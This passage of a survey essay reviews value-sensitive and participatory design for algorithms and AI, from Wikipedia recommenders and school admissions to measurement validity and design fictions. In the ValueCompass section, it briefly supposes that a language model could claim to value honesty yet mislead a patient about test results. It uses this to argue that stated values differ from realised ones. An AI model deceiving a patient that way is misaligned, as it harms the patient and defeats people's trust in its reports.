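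The researchers built a screen that shows the dispatcher the algorithm's twelve recommendations and how each group ranked them, and the dispatcher chooses. Almost all the participants who tried it were glad that a person still made the final decision. As of 2019, the researchers had connected the screen to the charity's existing software and planned to use it in the field next. *Learning Social Welfare Functions* (2024) later used the models of 18 stakeholders to simulate how a program could learn a group's way of weighing its members' interests. These simulations don't show how the system would work at the charity.

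### Two studies on Wikipedia

Wikipedia's editors had reason to distrust algorithms. Automated tools that removed bad edits had also driven away well-meaning newcomers, despite a community policy against "biting" them. Editors had fought the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs the site, over software changes it introduced. By 2017, the community's rules stated that researchers who disrupted it could lose their editing privileges. In PD, participants should have the power to refuse, and the editors had some of it because the researchers needed their cooperation under these rules.

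*Value-Sensitive Algorithm Design* (Zhu, Yu and colleagues, 2018) adapted VSD for algorithms and tried it on recruitment for WikiProjects, which are groups of Wikipedia editors who work together on a subject such as medicine or military history. The number of active projects had fallen from a peak of about 2,157 to 506 by July 2017, and only 12% of those 506 had more than ten active members. The researchers wanted to recommend suitable new members to the organisers.

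Their method has five steps. Designers find out what the stakeholders value, build prototypes, work out with the community how to try them, and then put them into use and revise them in response to feedback. Finally, they evaluate whether stakeholders accept the algorithm, whether it is accurate and how it affects the community. A recommender could therefore predict perfectly who would join a project and still fail if organisers hated using it or if it recruited only people who resembled existing members.

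For the first step, the researchers posted questions on the discussion pages of 23 WikiProjects, and 59 members of 17 projects replied. Of these, 29 said explicitly that they were interested in recruiting. Some welcomed the idea of a recommender because they missed people when they looked for candidates by hand. The researchers relied on earlier studies to learn what newcomers and Wikipedia as a whole needed, so the organisers had the most direct influence on the design.

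In six months of use, 16 organisers representing 18 projects received 385 recommendations and sent 100 invitations. They invited experienced and inexperienced editors equally, a good sign for a community worried about putting off beginners. Invited editors who were experienced but new to the project became significantly more active in it than a baseline group. Zhu and colleagues do not report the same gain for inexperienced editors, who presumably needed the help more. Organisers chose whom to invite, so part of the difference may reflect their skill at spotting keen editors.

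Lee and colleagues contrast their method with the Wikipedia team's, in which designers interpret what stakeholders say and decide the trade-offs. The contrast is fair, though the Wikipedia team got further in testing its algorithm, because organisers used it in practice and the researchers could measure the results.

The second study examined a system that was already in wide use. The Objective Revision Evaluation Service, or ORES, estimates the quality of edits and articles so that other programs can, for example, point patrollers to likely vandalism. It had been running since 2015 and covered 42 languages when Smith, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Keeping Community in the Loop*, published interviews with 16 people who built, used or studied it. Five shared values emerged:

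- reducing the work of maintaining Wikipedia;
- keeping human judgement as the final authority;
- supporting people's different ways of working;
- encouraging positive engagement with different groups of editors;
- making both people and algorithms trustworthy to the community.

The researchers found conflicts between values but no obvious conflicts between groups, although they had expected different groups to emphasise different values. To see how values could conflict, suppose that 50 of 1,000 edits are vandalism. A cautious setting flags 30 of them along with 10 good edits, while a stricter one flags 45 along with 100 good edits. The stricter setting catches more vandalism but gives patrollers more than three times as many edits to check. Having a program undo all 145 would save that work, but it would take the decision away from people and undo 100 good edits, many of them perhaps from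 newcomers.

The apparent agreement between groups deserves some caution. The researchers had difficulty recruiting newcomers, who have the most to lose from false alarms. The chief developer of ORES was both an author of the study and one of the 16 people interviewed. His colleagues sensibly kept him out of the analysis and invited the wider community to comment on a draft.

Smith and colleagues recommended, among other changes to systems like ORES, that developers make scores permanently available so that others can check and reproduce them, and that they let other people reuse and experiment with the system. They did not build a revised ORES and test whether it served the five values better. Their work identifies what an evaluation should cover, whereas the WikiProjects study also carried out an evaluation.

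### The choices nobody offered

Robertson and Salehi (2020), in *What If I Don't Like Any Of The Choices?*, challenge the idea that collecting people's preferences is enough to make an algorithm democratic. They argue that systems built on this idea assume that people have fixed preferences among the available options, that these preferences capture everything relevant about their needs, and that they can be combined to find what is best for the group.

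Their example is school admissions in San Francisco. From 2011, families ranked the schools they wanted, and an algorithm assigned places to match those rankings as closely as capacity allowed. The district hoped for mixed classrooms and fairer access to good schools. But the system was hard for families to use and made segregation worse, and in 2018 the district's board voted to redesign it.

The families' rankings reflected their time, social circles and access to transportation as well as what each child needed. Parents had 72 elementary schools to consider, and some didn't have time to research them. They relied on friends for information, and white, wealthier parents reported that their friends strongly preferred a few schools, often those with more families like their own. A parent without a car might rank a school lower because no bus went there, and the algorithm would treat that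 ranking the same way as one based on dislike of the school.

The African American Parent Advisory Council asked the district to create high-quality programmes in neighbourhoods with few resources and to protect local children's access to them. Families could not express this wish in their rankings because they could only rank schools that already existed. Robertson and Salehi point out that even if every child had got their first choice, the schools would have remained heavily segregated and the district would have failed to meet its own goals.

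This objection applies less to the Pittsburgh project, because its factors came from interviews and participants decided how to weigh them. Robertson and Salehi cite it as an example of letting people influence a system's parameters as well as its output. They also accept that combining preferences can build trust where people have roughly equal power and resources. But the Pittsburgh participants could still only choose who got the next donation. Their answers to pairwise questions could not reveal, for example, that a pantry that kept turning away meat might need a refrigerator more than a higher ranking.

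People may also want no algorithm at all. Smith and colleagues describe a plan by public authorities in St Paul, Minnesota, to use pupils' data to predict which children were at high risk of juvenile delinquency. Residents protested, partly because they feared bias against children of colour, and the authorities dropped the plan. A survey asking those residents which data the system should use would have missed their main objection, which was to having the system at all.

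*The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (2023) suggests that participants rarely get to set the objective. It reviewed 80 projects that reported participatory methods. Stakeholders could not rule out AI as a solution in any of them, and only eight projects let people influence matters such as the type of model, the objective or the decision threshold. Sixty-eight collected preferences or values through methods such as surveys, interviews and role play, and 57 of those consulted people just once. The search favoured computing conferences and covered only AI projects, so it would have missed communities that considered AI and decided against it. The review still shows that participation is usually narrow once a project has started.

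Robertson and Salehi propose adding public discussion and letting families state priorities, such as closeness to home, instead of naming schools. They also want families to have tools for exploring what a rule would do. In 2014 a doctoral student used simulations to show San Francisco officials that a proposal to give local children higher priority would make access less fair, and the officials rejected it. Parents with the same simulations could have proposed their own rules, though many would have needed help using the simulations.

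### Time and scale

Designers reply that participation has practical limits. One researcher interviewed for *The Participatory Turn in AI Design*, who had worked on allocating resources with the help of volunteers, pointed out that people can't vote "like 100 times a day". There might be only a minute or a minute and a half for each decision. A model can vote on a person's behalf every time, whereas food would spoil if every delivery required a public meeting. Another interviewee said that participation in practice often meant two hours of someone's time, and argued that this was better than nothing.

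The first point is a good reason to use models for routine decisions. It doesn't justify leaving people out of bigger decisions, such as which factors to include, how many votes each group gets and whether to have the system, which come up rarely enough for people to make in person. The second point is weaker, because *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* warns that token participation can reinforce existing inequalities or crowd out something more meaningful.

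Models also go out of date. The researcher who mentioned the 100 votes found that many people's priorities had changed a great deal by the end of the process. Someone might first want resources nearby and then, after comparing cases, start to consider poverty. Lee and colleagues planned to explore an open system that people could join at any time and where they could update their models. A simpler check would be to give participants a few new comparisons every six months and retrain any model that no longer predicted their answers.

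Later researchers have tried to involve participants at an earlier stage. In *Komitee Equal Shares* (2025), a citizens' committee used an algorithm to divide a budget among projects. The algorithm builds on the Method of Equal Shares, which gives every voter an equal part of the money and funds a project when its supporters can jointly afford it. Before the algorithm ran, the committee defined the areas it wanted projects to affect, and these became parameters of the calculation. This partly answers Robertson and Salehi's objection, because the citizens set some of the terms of the choice as well as voting. The paper shows that their definitions influenced which projects received money, but not that the funded projects served the public better.

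Doing something similar with a large language model is harder because an outside group usually can't change its objective. For *AI Chatbots for Mental Health* (2025), Yoo, Rodriguez, Shi and Saha drew on Value-Sensitive Algorithm Design and had 17 people with experience of depression try a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-4o. The researchers identified five values: informational support, emotional support, personalisation, privacy and crisis management. They turned these into design recommendations and a checklist for reducing harm, but did not change the model's training.

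*Scaling Participation in Modular AI Systems* (2026) proposes that stakeholders instead contribute separate models that work together as one system. It suggests that these models could each rank the options in a decision and that a Borda count could combine the rankings, as in Pittsburgh. Its researchers haven't tried this form of collective decision-making, and they themselves assembled and ran the systems they evaluated.

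## Measuring whether a system serves the values found

Once the housing association starts using its repair tool, it has to find out whether tenants are safer and treated more equally. It can't observe safety or equal treatment directly, so it has to pick indicators, such as how many days a tenant waits for someone to fix a gas leak. A badly chosen indicator can waste the earlier work of learning the right values from the right people, because the association would be measuring something else.

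### From a value to a number

*Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) borrows a framework for this problem from the social sciences. It treats fairness, socioeconomic status and teacher effectiveness as constructs, which are abstractions that researchers cannot observe and must infer from things they can. Researchers operationalise a construct by turning it into a procedure that produces a number. Every such procedure relies on assumptions, and Jacobs and Wallach argue that many harms attributed to unfair algorithms come from a mismatch between the construct and the procedure.

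Even measuring height takes some assumptions. Someone has to decide whether shoes and hair count, and for a wheelchair user who needs a desk, sitting height may matter more than standing height. The readings also contain errors. If ĥₙ is the nth reading, h is the true height and εₙ is the error, then

ĥₙ = h + εₙ

With a good ruler, the errors scatter evenly around zero, so the average of many readings gets close to the true height h. On dating websites, men and women both exaggerate their height, but men do so more often and by more. Averaging even a million profiles would therefore still give too high a figure and overstate the difference between men and women.

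Universal Credit, the British benefits system, had a more harmful error, which Jacobs and Wallach take from a Human Rights Watch report. The software added up the wages paid into a claimant's account during a rolling one-month period. Someone who received £1,000 on 30 March and another £1,000 on 29 April could appear to earn £2,000 a month, and would lose benefits as a result. The software recorded both payments correctly but wrongly assumed that one month's deposits were one month's wage.

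Some assumptions are easier to miss because they are part of a definition. COMPAS, a program that estimates the risk that an American defendant will reoffend, counts a new arrest within two years as reoffending. But arrests also depend on where police look, and some offenders never get caught.

Construct validity is the degree to which a procedure measures what it is meant to measure. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), a paper about using language models as judges, summarises several aspects of validity that Jacobs and Wallach distinguish. Suppose the association asks 1,000 tenants to rate the repair tool from 1 to 5, and uses the ratings to measure how well the tool serves them. The table applies five of these aspects to the survey.

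| Aspect of validity | Question | What the association could check |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Does the measure cover everything relevant? | Whether one overall rating leaves out something tenants care about, such as getting a mistake corrected |
| Convergent | Does it agree with other measures of the same thing? | Whether ratings are lower where repair records show long waits |
| Discriminant | Does it also pick up something else? | Whether tenants are really rating the plumber, or their rent |
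| Predictive | Does it predict what it should? | Whether tenants who give low ratings later make more complaints |
| Hypothesis | Does it fit what people already know? | Whether ratings drop in weeks when staff shortages delay urgent repairs |

The association should also check reliability, which is how stable the answers are. If nothing has changed, a tenant who gives the tool a 4 today should give it about a 4 in two weeks. But a reliable measure can still be invalid, since tenants might consistently rate the plumber rather than the tool.

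Validity is a matter of degree and depends on the setting. The same rating question can be a fair measure of the tool for tenants who use the online form, because they see its questions and the place in the queue it gives them. It can be a poor measure for tenants who telephone, who may not know the tool exists and may be rating how the call went.

Better measurement can't settle a dispute about what a value means, such as whether even treatment of tenants means equal waiting times. Jacobs and Wallach call fairness an essentially contested construct for this reason. They want people to debate such disagreements openly, because presenting them as a choice between formulas makes them harder to follow for the people the system is most likely to affect.

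### UrbanSim's indicators

VSD's fullest treatment of indicators comes from the UrbanSim project. *Informing public deliberation* (Borning, Friedman and colleagues, 2005) describes designing the program's indicators for stakeholders with "fundamental disagreements" about land use and transport. For each plan, UrbanSim reports its projections as yearly indicators over 30 years, such as population density by neighbourhood, the ratio of car trips to bus trips, and the cost of land per acre.

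People can accept the same projection and disagree about whether it is good news. A rise in land prices helps an owner who wants to sell and hurts a family looking for a first home. The UrbanSim team therefore separated the description of each indicator from arguments about what level is desirable. In the Technical Documentation, every indicator had its own page with a definition, advice on interpreting it, the code that calculated it and tests of that code. A sceptical resident, or more likely an expert helping her, could check how the program calculated a number.

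The arguments went into separate web pages called Indicator Perspectives, where outside organisations explained which indicators mattered most to them and how to judge the plans. Friedman, Borning and colleagues (2008), in *Laying the Foundations for Public Participation and Value Advocacy*, compare the arrangement to Washington State's voter pamphlet, which prints an official description of each ballot initiative and then the arguments of supporters and opponents. They claim only that it is useful to separate text that mainly describes from text that mainly advocates. They don't claim that the descriptive text is neutral, and they note that people often go to court over the official titles of initiatives.

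The team began with three organisations that had different politics and roles: an environmental group called Northwest Environment Watch, the government of King County (which includes Seattle) and the Washington Association of Realtors. The environmental group concentrated on sprawl and chose two indicators for it, a map of population density and the fraction of people living in compact neighbourhoods. The fraction is a single figure for the whole region, so it is easier to compare between plans, while the map shows which places have changed.

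King County's pages showed that the county tracked land use, economics, affordable housing, transport and the environment, while UrbanSim at that time provided indicators only for land use. A plan could have scored well on every available indicator without anyone knowing how it would affect affordable housing. The team found this failure of content validity because an organisation with its own list of concerns had tried to use the system. The realtors' principles included good schools and safe neighbourhoods, which would probably be hard to measure at all with a simulation of land use and transport.

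Organisations could recommend new indicators, but the UrbanSim team decided which to build. Friedman and colleagues acknowledge that an organisation had more control over its own perspective than in an equal partnership, and less control over which indicators the program would calculate. All three organisations asked the researchers to write the first draft of their pages, and the researchers based each draft on what the organisation had already published. One organisation then edited its pages directly and the other two sent corrections.

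The researchers had preferred partners with published views, since that made the work easier. This is understandable for a prototype, but it favours groups that already have staff and a position. A renters' group that met in someone's kitchen could have had as much at stake without having published anything.

Friedman and colleagues tested the design with citizens already engaged in public issues, before UrbanSim was in wide public use. They report evidence that it met its three goals: turning affected organisations into users, giving them influence over development, and allowing advocacy while making the system more legitimate. But a successful test of the web pages can't show that public debate improved, or that the region chose plans that served its residents better.

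An evaluator of an AI system could still copy most of this. The housing association could publish a page on its measure of even treatment, with the formula, the code and a warning that the score can rise when the tool gets worse for fluent writers. The tenant who would rather measure waiting times could present that indicator beside it, with her reasons for preferring it. Tenants who disagreed about the tool could then at least agree on the numbers.

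### Results by group and by value

The survey of 1,000 tenants shows why it also matters how the association adds up its results. Of these tenants, 900 use the online form and give the tool an average rating of 4.2. The other 100 can only telephone, and their average is 2.0. The overall mean is

(900 × 4.2 + 100 × 2.0) / 1,000 = 3.98

The association had set a pass mark of 3.5. The tool passes comfortably overall but scores far below that mark among tenants who telephone.

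The tenants who telephone could not have changed this result, given the online group's ratings. Even if all 100 had given the lowest rating of 1, the mean would have been 3.88. In general, if a share p of tenants gives an average rating of b and the rest give an average of a, the mean is (1 − p)a + pb. With a = 4.2 and b = 2.0, the mean falls to 3.5 only when p reaches about 0.32, so almost a third of tenants would have to be as unhappy as the telephone group before the tool failed. By reporting only the mean, the association would be deciding how large a group has to be before its problems count, probably without noticing that this is a moral decision.

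An average across values can mislead in the same way. Suppose each tenant's overall rating is the average of three answers, about how easy it is to report a fault, how quickly urgent repairs happen and how easy it is to get a mistake corrected.

| | Online (900) | Telephone only (100) | All tenants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting a fault | 4.7 | 1.2 | 4.35 |
| Speed of urgent repairs | 4.6 | 1.4 | 4.28 |
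| Getting a mistake corrected | 3.3 | 3.4 | 3.31 |
| Average | 4.2 | 2.0 | 3.98 |

The association has to report each value for each group to find both that online tenants have trouble getting mistakes corrected and that tenants who telephone rate reporting and urgent repairs very badly. If it reported only the average for each group, it would conclude that the online tenants were satisfied. If it reported only the average for each value, it would conclude that reporting and urgent repairs were fine. The two problems also need different remedies, since better telephone service would help the 100 tenants who telephone, but almost everyone would benefit from an easier way to appeal.

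Both traditions give reasons to report results like this. In VSD, a moral value such as safety still counts even when few people are in danger. In PD, people who will live with a system have a right to be heard, and a mean hardly satisfies that right if their answers can't bring it below the pass mark.

The usual objection is that small groups produce unreliable averages, which matters much more with four tenants than with 100. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of about 1, the standard error of the mean for 100 tenants is about 1/√100 = 0.1, so a random sample would be very unlikely to average 2.0 if the true figure were 3.5. With four tenants the standard error is about 0.5, and the average could be off by a whole point. Checking many groups also produces false alarms. An evaluator who runs 50 comparisons, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, should expect two or three even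 if the tool serves everybody equally well.

The association can limit false alarms by choosing the groups in advance, based on whom tenants and staff consider at risk. If a very small group gives a bad rating, someone should talk to its members before anyone draws a conclusion. The association also has to reach tenants who have stopped reporting faults, because a sample taken from repair records may leave out the people the tool serves worst.

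### What people and models say they value

In *ValueCompass*, Shen, Knearem and colleagues (2024) tried to measure language models' values by giving models and people the same questionnaire. It covers 56 values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic human values, including equality, obedience and an exciting life. Respondents read about an AI system assisting someone with healthcare, education, collaborative writing or public-sector decisions. They then rated their agreement that AI assistants should align with each value, from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree), or marked the value as irrelevant. The results look different when broken down by group.

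The researchers surveyed 112 people in seven countries. Because a model's answer can change with the wording, they gave five models eight versions of each question and averaged the results. They then sorted the ratings into "agree" and "disagree" and compared people with models using an F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1. The model with the best average, a version of DeepSeek-R1, scored 0.529 overall, but it scored 0.685 for Germany and 0.255 for India. A Canadian hospital that chose this model for its average would have picked the worst match of the five for Canada by this measure.

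These country scores are unreliable, however. The survey had four people for each combination of country and setting, so India's result comes from only 16 people. Reporting the results by country was right, but a sample this small can't show what Indians in general want from AI.

The F1 score is also easy to misread as the share of values on which people and models agree. Researchers usually calculate it for the cases they code as 1, which in this study are the disagreements. Suppose that people reject 10 of the 56 values, a model rejects 20, and 8 of the rejected values are the same. The F1 score is twice the overlap divided by the total number of rejections:

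F1 = (2 × 8) / (10 + 20) = 0.53

Yet the person's and the model's answers match on 42 of the 56 values (75%). If Shen and colleagues followed the usual convention, 0.529 could describe a model whose answers match people's most of the time but reject many values that people accept.

An earlier version of the study, *A Framework of Fundamental Values for Human-AI Alignment* (Shen, Knearem and colleagues, 2024), gave a much more favourable impression. It surveyed 72 people about 49 values and found that people and models were on the same side for 38 of them (78%), with a correlation of 0.81 between their average ratings. The later version used different people, models, values, wording and scoring, so nobody can tell from the two results whether models had moved closer to people or further away.

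The wording of the questions also affected the findings. In the earlier version, people seemed to reject "a world at peace" as a value for AI to uphold, but the statement they rated was that AI should "participate in democracy and embrace diversity". Someone who wants peace could reject that statement because she doesn't want software taking part in politics. The later questionnaire describes the value as being free of war and conflict, which is closer to what most people mean by peace.

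Even a perfect questionnaire would measure only stated values. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes models can report their values accurately. A model could rate honesty highly and then mislead a patient about her test results. The healthcare setting was a written scenario, and no patients took part. The comparison is useful for finding disagreements to investigate, such as the models' tendency to reject national security when people endorsed it. To learn about realised values, an evaluator has to examine what the models do and what happens to people afterwards.

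### Checklists and ratings of a prototype

An evaluator can examine the system itself instead of asking a model about its values. Yurrita, Murray-Rust and colleagues (2022) provide a way to do this for eleven values in *Towards a multi-stakeholder value-based assessment framework for algorithmic systems*. They drew the values mainly from published AI ethics principles, because they found that audits focused on bias and neglected what is harder to count, such as whether people can contest a decision. They arranged the values in a circle, with related values side by side and competing values opposite each other.

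The evaluator chooses the values that matter for the project, breaks them down into criteria and looks for evidence that the system meets each criterion. This evidence can be a number, a practice or a document. The evaluator then identifies the stakeholders and finds a suitable way to explain the evidence to each group, so that the groups can discuss conflicts between the values.

In one example, a team is building a system that accepts or refuses life insurance applications. The team wants the system to be explainable and to protect privacy, but these values conflict because some methods explain a decision by comparing the applicant with people in the training data, which could reveal those people's medical information. Developers and auditors can use a software tool that shows what would have to change for the system to accept an application. Applicants need plainer answers to questions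 such as "why?" and "why not?". Medical and insurance experts also join the discussion.

This framework covers more than a bias test, but much of its evidence concerns what the developers did. For privacy, it lists items such as a written declaration of consent, a statement of how long the company keeps the data, a form for objecting and techniques for obscuring the data. An insurer could have all of these while its customers misunderstood the declaration and never found the form. For fairness, the framework lists numerical measures but sets no thresholds, since what is good enough depends on the use. Yurrita and colleagues add that equal error rates can still be unfair if errors are too frequent, and that these measures describe the system's output, not what happens as a result. For example, they can include the share of applicants the system wrongly refuses, but not whether a refused applicant's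 family later loses its home, which is closer to a realised value.

The insurance team is hypothetical, and Yurrita and colleagues say they still have to test their framework's validity. They found many tools for explaining fairness measures to developers and auditors but few for explaining them to the people affected, who would need such tools to take part in the discussion.

Chatbots raise the same difficulty. In *The Value-Sensitive Conversational Agent Co-Design Framework*, Sadek, Calvo and Mougenot (2024) found no standard way to measure how well a design reflects stakeholders' values. Developers or experts often assess the system themselves. Sadek and colleagues found only one study that explicitly assessed value-sensitivity, in which the researchers filled in an ethics matrix based on discussions among users. Sadek and colleagues consider this a step in the right direction but worry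 about the researchers' subjectivity.

Their alternative is to let the intended users make the comparison. In a workshop, developers and other stakeholders match the chatbot's possible abilities to situations that involve stakeholders' values, agree on requirements, and act out conversations. The researchers turn the role play into a script. A conversation designer who hasn't followed their method writes another script from the same brief and one of the workshop's use cases. Users then rate how well each script reflects the values from the workshop and, separately, their own values. The separate ratings are useful because a chatbot could reflect the values from the workshop and still be wrong for most of its users.

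The outside designer misses the workshop discussion, so a better score might come from talking to stakeholders rather than from this particular method. A script from an ordinary workshop that didn't use the method would be a fairer comparison. Sadek and colleagues propose the survey but report no results from it.

Ratings of a script can show whether an answer sounds patronising or asks for too much personal information. But users can't tell from a script where the company will store their conversations, or whether they will come to rely on the chatbot after six months. A favourable rating is evidence about how people perceive the design, and perhaps about the values it embodies, but not about the values it realises in use.

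### Specifying the setting first

Holmes, Lacerda and Schwartz (2026), in *Making AI Evaluation Deployment-Relevant Through Context Specification*, argue that many benchmarks produce scores without making clear what real-world quality those scores measure. They propose that evaluators start from the setting where an organisation will use the system and define that quality with the people who will use it or live with its consequences, before choosing any test. They write that co-design and participatory methods already produce such definitions, but mainly to support design rather than evaluation.

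They illustrate this with a publicly owned railway that is considering an AI system for hiring operations controllers, who do safety-critical work. The system ranks applicants, and recruiters can question a chatbot about them. People at the railway raise their concerns in ordinary language, and the evaluators match each one to a construct. "Is this tool creating rework for my staff?" comes under productivity. A worry that employees will rely on the tool and lose their own skills comes under over-reliance, and a question about whether the tool shifts liability to frontline workers comes under accountability.

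The evaluators then describe how the system might produce each effect. For example, a busy recruiter may read only the applications the system ranks highest. The ranking would then determine who gets an interview, although officially the recruiter makes the choice. The evaluators use this explanation to decide what to observe. They can test the rankings with sample applications, but they have to watch recruiters at work to find out how far down the list the recruiters read.

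The results go into a document called a context brief, which links each concern to a construct and possible indicators. It also records what evidence the evaluators need, whether they can get it from the model's output alone, and what they are still assuming. The brief resembles a value hierarchy but also includes where to look for the evidence.

The approach could prevent the association from misreading its survey. If tenants who telephone wait longer for urgent repairs, the tool may be ranking their requests too low, or it may be ranking them correctly but only after the messages have sat on an answering machine for two days. Retraining the model would fix only the first problem, and the association couldn't tell which problem it had from the rating of 2.0 alone. With a brief that described how requests reach the tool, the association would have known to record when each tenant called and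 when staff entered the request.

Holmes and colleagues present the railway as an illustration, so it doesn't show that an organisation following their method would make a better decision. The method also leaves a good deal of power with whoever writes the brief. Holmes and colleagues suggest that language models could organise documents and propose topics before people meet, or stand in, to a limited extent, for stakeholders who are hard to reach. They add that learning about informal workarounds and time pressure usually requires talking to people directly. A model that proposes the topics may also narrow what people think to raise, as a ready-made list of values can.

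### How often VSD projects measure the result

Much of this work describes how someone could measure values, and VSD projects have done less measuring than VSD's methods would suggest. Winkler and Spiekermann examined which of the three kinds of investigation (conceptual, empirical and technical) projects carry out, and Gerdes and Frandsen drew attention to missing technical investigations. Conceptual and empirical work can establish, for example, that patients want control over their records and what they mean by control, but it takes a technical investigation to find out whether the software gives them that control.

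Skipping the technical work does more damage in an evaluation than in early design. A designer who knows what patients want can pass that on to engineers, who will eventually have to build something. An evaluator who only finds out what patients want hasn't checked whether the system provides it. The browser study remains a better model than a project that ends with a list of values, because it checked real products against explicit criteria for informed consent.

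AI developers are more likely to encounter these ideas in a toolkit, such as a deck of cards or an interactive website, than in an academic paper. Sadek, Constantinides and colleagues (2024), in *Guidelines for Integrating Value Sensitive Design in Responsible AI Toolkits*, examined how well such toolkits support VSD. From 63 toolkits, they selected 21 that were meant for technical staff and did not focus on regulation. Only six of these showed signs of recent use, judging by search rankings, practitioners' recommendations and community activity. These signs are indirect, and a company could use a toolkit privately, but the result suggests that many toolkits attract little interest after publication.

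Of the six toolkits, Sadek and colleagues chose two with comparable designs, one from Nokia and one from MIT. In four online workshops, 17 AI researchers matched the Nokia cards to VSD's list of values and used both toolkits to come up with ideas. The researchers largely agreed on the matches. Examples and open-ended questions helped them understand the values and think about how to include them in AI systems. Sadek and colleagues drew six guidelines for toolkit designers from the workshops.

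Most of the participants were students, and all were between 22 and 32. No patients, tenants or other outside stakeholders took part. The study tested whether toolkits help future developers think about values, but it did not study any system in use. A developer might understand privacy better after using the cards and still build an app that exposes people's records. Sadek and colleagues also cite a review of 27 toolkits, which found that the toolkits recommend involving stakeholders but give little guidance on how to find or engage them.

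An evaluator who uses VSD therefore has good reasons to ask its questions but much less evidence that the answers predict how people will fare. Researchers can get such evidence, as they did in the project with WikiProject organisers by measuring what their recommender did in use. The shortage of evidence does not show that VSD fails to produce systems that serve people's values, since many projects aim only to explore a problem or build a prototype and may have neither the money nor the permission to follow a system for years.

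For the housing association, a comparable study would begin before the tool was introduced. It would record how long tenants in each group waited for urgent repairs under the old system, and again six months and a year after the change. If some buildings got the tool earlier than others, the association could compare them to see whether a mild winter, rather than the tool, explained any improvement. The study would also need to ask tenants again what mattered to them.

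## Evaluating a system before anyone uses it

The housing association could find out whether its repair tool had helped tenants by comparing waiting times before and after introducing it. By then the association would have bought the tool, trained its staff on it and planned its contractors' days around it, so abandoning it after bad results would be expensive. If the association evaluated the tool before buying it, it could still refuse it, but there would be no experience of its use to study.

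David Collingridge described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's development, people can still control it but don't know enough about its harmful effects to justify doing so. Once the effects are apparent, control has become "costly and slow" (quoted in *Technology and Control under (Moral) Uncertainty*). *Social Control of Technological Risks* attributes this partly to people and institutions adjusting their behaviour to the technology, and to the formation of groups with an interest in keeping it.

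*Technology and Control under (Moral) Uncertainty* disputes that this is a true dilemma, and in practice both knowledge and control come in degrees. The association could learn a little from drawings of the tool, more from a prototype and still more from a trial in one building, but changing its plans became harder at each stage. Collingridge argued for technologies that are easy to correct. An evaluator can therefore try to learn about effects earlier or keep the system easy to change for longer.

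### Stories about systems that do not exist

Before anyone uses a system, designers can describe its use in a story. They have long written short scenarios in which one user completes one task, such as a tenant reporting a leak and getting an appointment. In 2007 Lisa Nathan and her colleagues extended these into value scenarios, with social robots and an application for avoiding crime in a city as examples. According to Friedman and colleagues, a value scenario also covers people who never use the system, the values at stake, and what happens when many people use it for a long time.

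In 2010, Alexei Czeskis and colleagues wrote roughly twenty such stories before they interviewed anyone about phone apps for monitoring teenagers. In one, Paul is raising his 14-year-old son, Ben, alone. A colleague, Betty, boasts that she secretly reads her daughter's text messages through an app called PhoneTracker, and tells Paul that parents who don't use something like it are negligent. He is appalled, but after hearing more from her, he installs it on Ben's phone. He finds nothing wrong, but he learns a lot about Ben's best friend, Jon, and wonders whether he should tell Jon's parents. Then Ben catches him looking at the app's website, and their relationship never quite recovers.

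A usability test of PhoneTracker would check whether Paul could log in and find the messages. The story also covers Jon, who is under surveillance although his own parents never installed anything, and Betty's idea of a good parent. That idea would put real pressure on Paul only if many parents had the app, so a trial with one family would miss it. The researchers addressed the same concern in their interviews by asking people to imagine being the parent of a monitored teenager, and then the parent of that teenager's friend.

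The writer of a value scenario decides how it ends, so a company selling PhoneTracker could write an equally believable one in which the app leads a father to his injured son. An evaluator can therefore use value scenarios to identify which effects to look for, but not to estimate how likely they are.

Designers have less control over the stories when the people affected write them. In one study, homeless young people wrote stories about phones and safety, and researchers later used 11 of them to test new designs. In the later workshop, homeless young people, service providers and police officers built phones out of paper and clay. They then picked a story and either changed their design to address it or wrote down why the design needed no change. In one of the original stories, a young woman explains that holding a phone to her ear while hitchhiking makes dangerous drivers less likely to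 stop. A phone too small for drivers to notice would not protect her in this way, even if it had many safety features.

### Unfinished fictions

A design fiction presents an imagined technology as part of a believable world. In *Enabling Value Sensitive AI Systems through Participatory Design Fictions*, Vera Liao and Michael Muller describe a participatory version in which the story stops when a character has to make a choice, and the participant writes what comes next.

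In one story, two parents returning to work need someone to look after their baby for an hour or two at the end of each day. They visit the Bot Store and copy the settings of their friends' robot nanny. The story breaks off as they start to change its personality, skin colour and gender. Participants have to decide what they want from the robot, but because shopping is familiar, they don't need to understand how it works.

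Liao and Muller tried their stories with six volunteers and in a short workshop at a meeting on human-computer interaction. Participants wanted some things that would appear on most lists of requirements, such as a robot nanny that was punctual and never had accidents. They also wanted it to carry on the family's language and habits, and to encourage the baby to interact with other people. They differed widely over how independent the robot should be and how much privacy the family needed.

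The format affected what evidence the researchers got. In interviews they could ask why someone made a choice, while people who wrote alone were more willing to imagine the consequences of a choice. The workshop group would have struggled to agree on one nanny, so the researchers asked them to design the shop's list of options instead. This gave the researchers a wider range of values but avoided the question of which should take priority when two conflict.

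Another story asked whether the owner of an apple orchard should use robots or migrant workers to pick the fruit. Participants rejected the choice, and one suggestion was to keep human pickers for the most expensive varieties and use robots for the rest. A survey that offered only the two original options would have missed that answer. The nanny story, however, assumed that the parents would buy a robot, so a participant who thought the parents should ask for shorter working hours would have had to contradict the plot.

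The trial showed that unfinished stories can bring out values, but it had too few participants to show that they do so better than an ordinary interview. The range of such methods has grown since then. *A Taxonomy of Design Futures Processes for Ethical Reflection on Technologies* (Mauri, Bozzon and Colombo, 2026) classifies them to help researchers and practitioners plan their own activities.

### A wildfire app that existed only as drawings

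Researchers can also show people a plan and ask whether they would use the system. Hosseini, Azarbayjani and colleagues did this in *From Community Values to AI Design Constraints* (2026) for a phone app that would estimate the wildfire risk to a home in Los Angeles County. In January 2025 the Palisades and Eaton fires destroyed more than 16,000 structures there, sometimes burning one house but not the one next door. Residents would photograph the outside of their homes, and the app would combine the photographs with data such as satellite images, weather data and records of past fires to produce a risk score and recommendations.

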